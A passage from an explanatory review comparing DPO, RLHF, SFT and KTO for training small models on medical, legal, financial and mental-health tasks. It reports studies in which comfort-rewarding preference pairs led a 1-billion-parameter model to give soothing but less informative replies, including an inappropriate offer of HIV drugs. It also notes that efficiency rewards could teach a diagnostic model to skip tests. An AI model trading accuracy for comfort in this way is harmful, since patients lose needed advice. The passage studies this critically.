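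The ultrasound results were better than Wang and colleagues' safety tests would suggest, since pairing human answers with a model's own answers worked badly in those tests. The pairing may have worked for ultrasound because SFT had already taught the model the physicians' style, so the main difference left between the two reports was the model's errors. The task is also relatively easy, since the physician supplies the findings and the model mainly has to avoid mixing them up.

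Reinforcement learning can pursue the same goal when a reference report is available. The review *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes systems, developed before today's language models, whose reward was the overlap between the medical facts in the generated report and those in the reference. One of them improved a standard measure of factual accuracy by 22.1%. A more recent review, *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025), lists an RLHF project in which a language model supplied the preferences for chest X-ray reports. Its example of DPO is the work on invented examinations. These projects used different models and had different goals, so they cannot show which method suits radiology better.

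### Comfort at the expense of information

DPO works less well when the preference pairs contrast two qualities that patients need together. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) wanted a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to both inform and reassure frightened patients. They had a language model rewrite real doctors' replies in a soothing tone, then used each rewrite as the chosen answer in a DPO pair and the doctor's original as the rejected one.

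The table shows how soothing another language model found the replies, and how much their wording overlapped with what the doctors had written.

| Training | Soothing tone | Overlap with doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |

DPO produced the most soothing replies but moved further from the doctors' answers than SFT or KTO did. The design of the preference pairs probably explains this. Both answers in a pair were supposed to contain the same medical information, so they differed mainly in tone, and DPO did little to preserve the rest. SFT trained the model to reproduce the whole reply, including the advice.

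Word overlap is a crude measure of medical content, but the sample replies show specific faults in the DPO model's answers. One patient described burning pain in the feet and asked whether the nerves could recover. The SFT model suggested a compressed nerve as a possible cause and recommended a neurologist and an MRI scan. The DPO model offered sympathy and an appointment but named no possible cause. Another patient feared HIV after a condom broke, despite several negative tests over three months. The DPO model offered to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, although preventive treatment has to start within 72 hours of exposure.

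The SFT and KTO models were also unreliable. In the HIV case, the SFT model wrote that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV. In the other case, the KTO model attributed the pain to long-term use of a drug that the patient had taken for only a few days. A 1-billion-parameter model may have too little medical knowledge for this job, regardless of its tone.

*Empathy by Design* (2025) reports that DPO made several models' replies to family caregivers both more empathetic and more factually precise. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one measure of how closely replies matched the meaning of the reference answers rose from 0.793 to 0.834. A reply can resemble a good answer and still contain a dangerous error, so the higher score doesn't prove that the replies became more accurate. But it suggests that the 1-billion-parameter model lost information because of its size or its preference pairs,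 and that DPO doesn't inevitably cause such a loss.

A clinic could build better pairs by keeping the tone the same and varying the advice. For the patient who fears having HIV, both replies could be kind, but only the chosen one would explain what the negative tests mean. Other pairs could keep the advice the same and vary the tone. With both kinds in training, the model couldn't reduce the loss on every pair just by sounding more sympathetic.

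In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to lead a diagnosis from the patient's first complaint, asking a physician to examine the patient or run tests when necessary. To create the training preferences, they sampled several possible next steps at each stage and ranked those that led to a correct diagnosis highest. Among these, steps that required less work from the physician ranked higher. This encourages efficiency, but it could also teach the model to skip a test that would have caught a rare but serious condition. A separate model flags high-risk cases so that a physician can take over.

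### Law, finance and mental health

No published study seems to have compared RLHF with DPO on the same small model in law, finance or mental health. Developers in these fields therefore have to rely on results from medicine and from general tests, which apply better to some tasks than to others.

Some legal and financial errors resemble the invented X-rays. A program can check whether a cited case exists, or whether a revenue figure matches the company's accounts. A developer could collect the answers that fail, correct only the false part, and pair each original with its correction for DPO. Reinforcement learning could use the same check as a reward, provided the reward also favours complete answers.

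Questions with known answers would also make a direct comparison of DPO and PPO fairly cheap. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) describes a suitable medical design. For DPO, the model writes five answers to each question, and a verifier picks out pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. PPO can use the same questions, with a reward for correctness. A law firm or a bank could copy this design, but it would learn only which method produces more correct answers. For matters of judgement, such as whether a settlement is wise or an investment suits a client, the reward would have to come from experts' preferences.

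Mental health is the hardest case. A reply's effect may not be clear for weeks, so neither a program nor a labeller can easily tell which of two answers helped. People may also prefer the more comforting reply, and training on pairs that reward comfort can remove much of a model's useful advice, as happened with the 1-billion-parameter medical model. A developer who trains a small model for mental health should have clinicians write pairs in which the rejected reply is warm but misses a sign of danger, and should test separately whether the model still directs people in crisis to urgent help.
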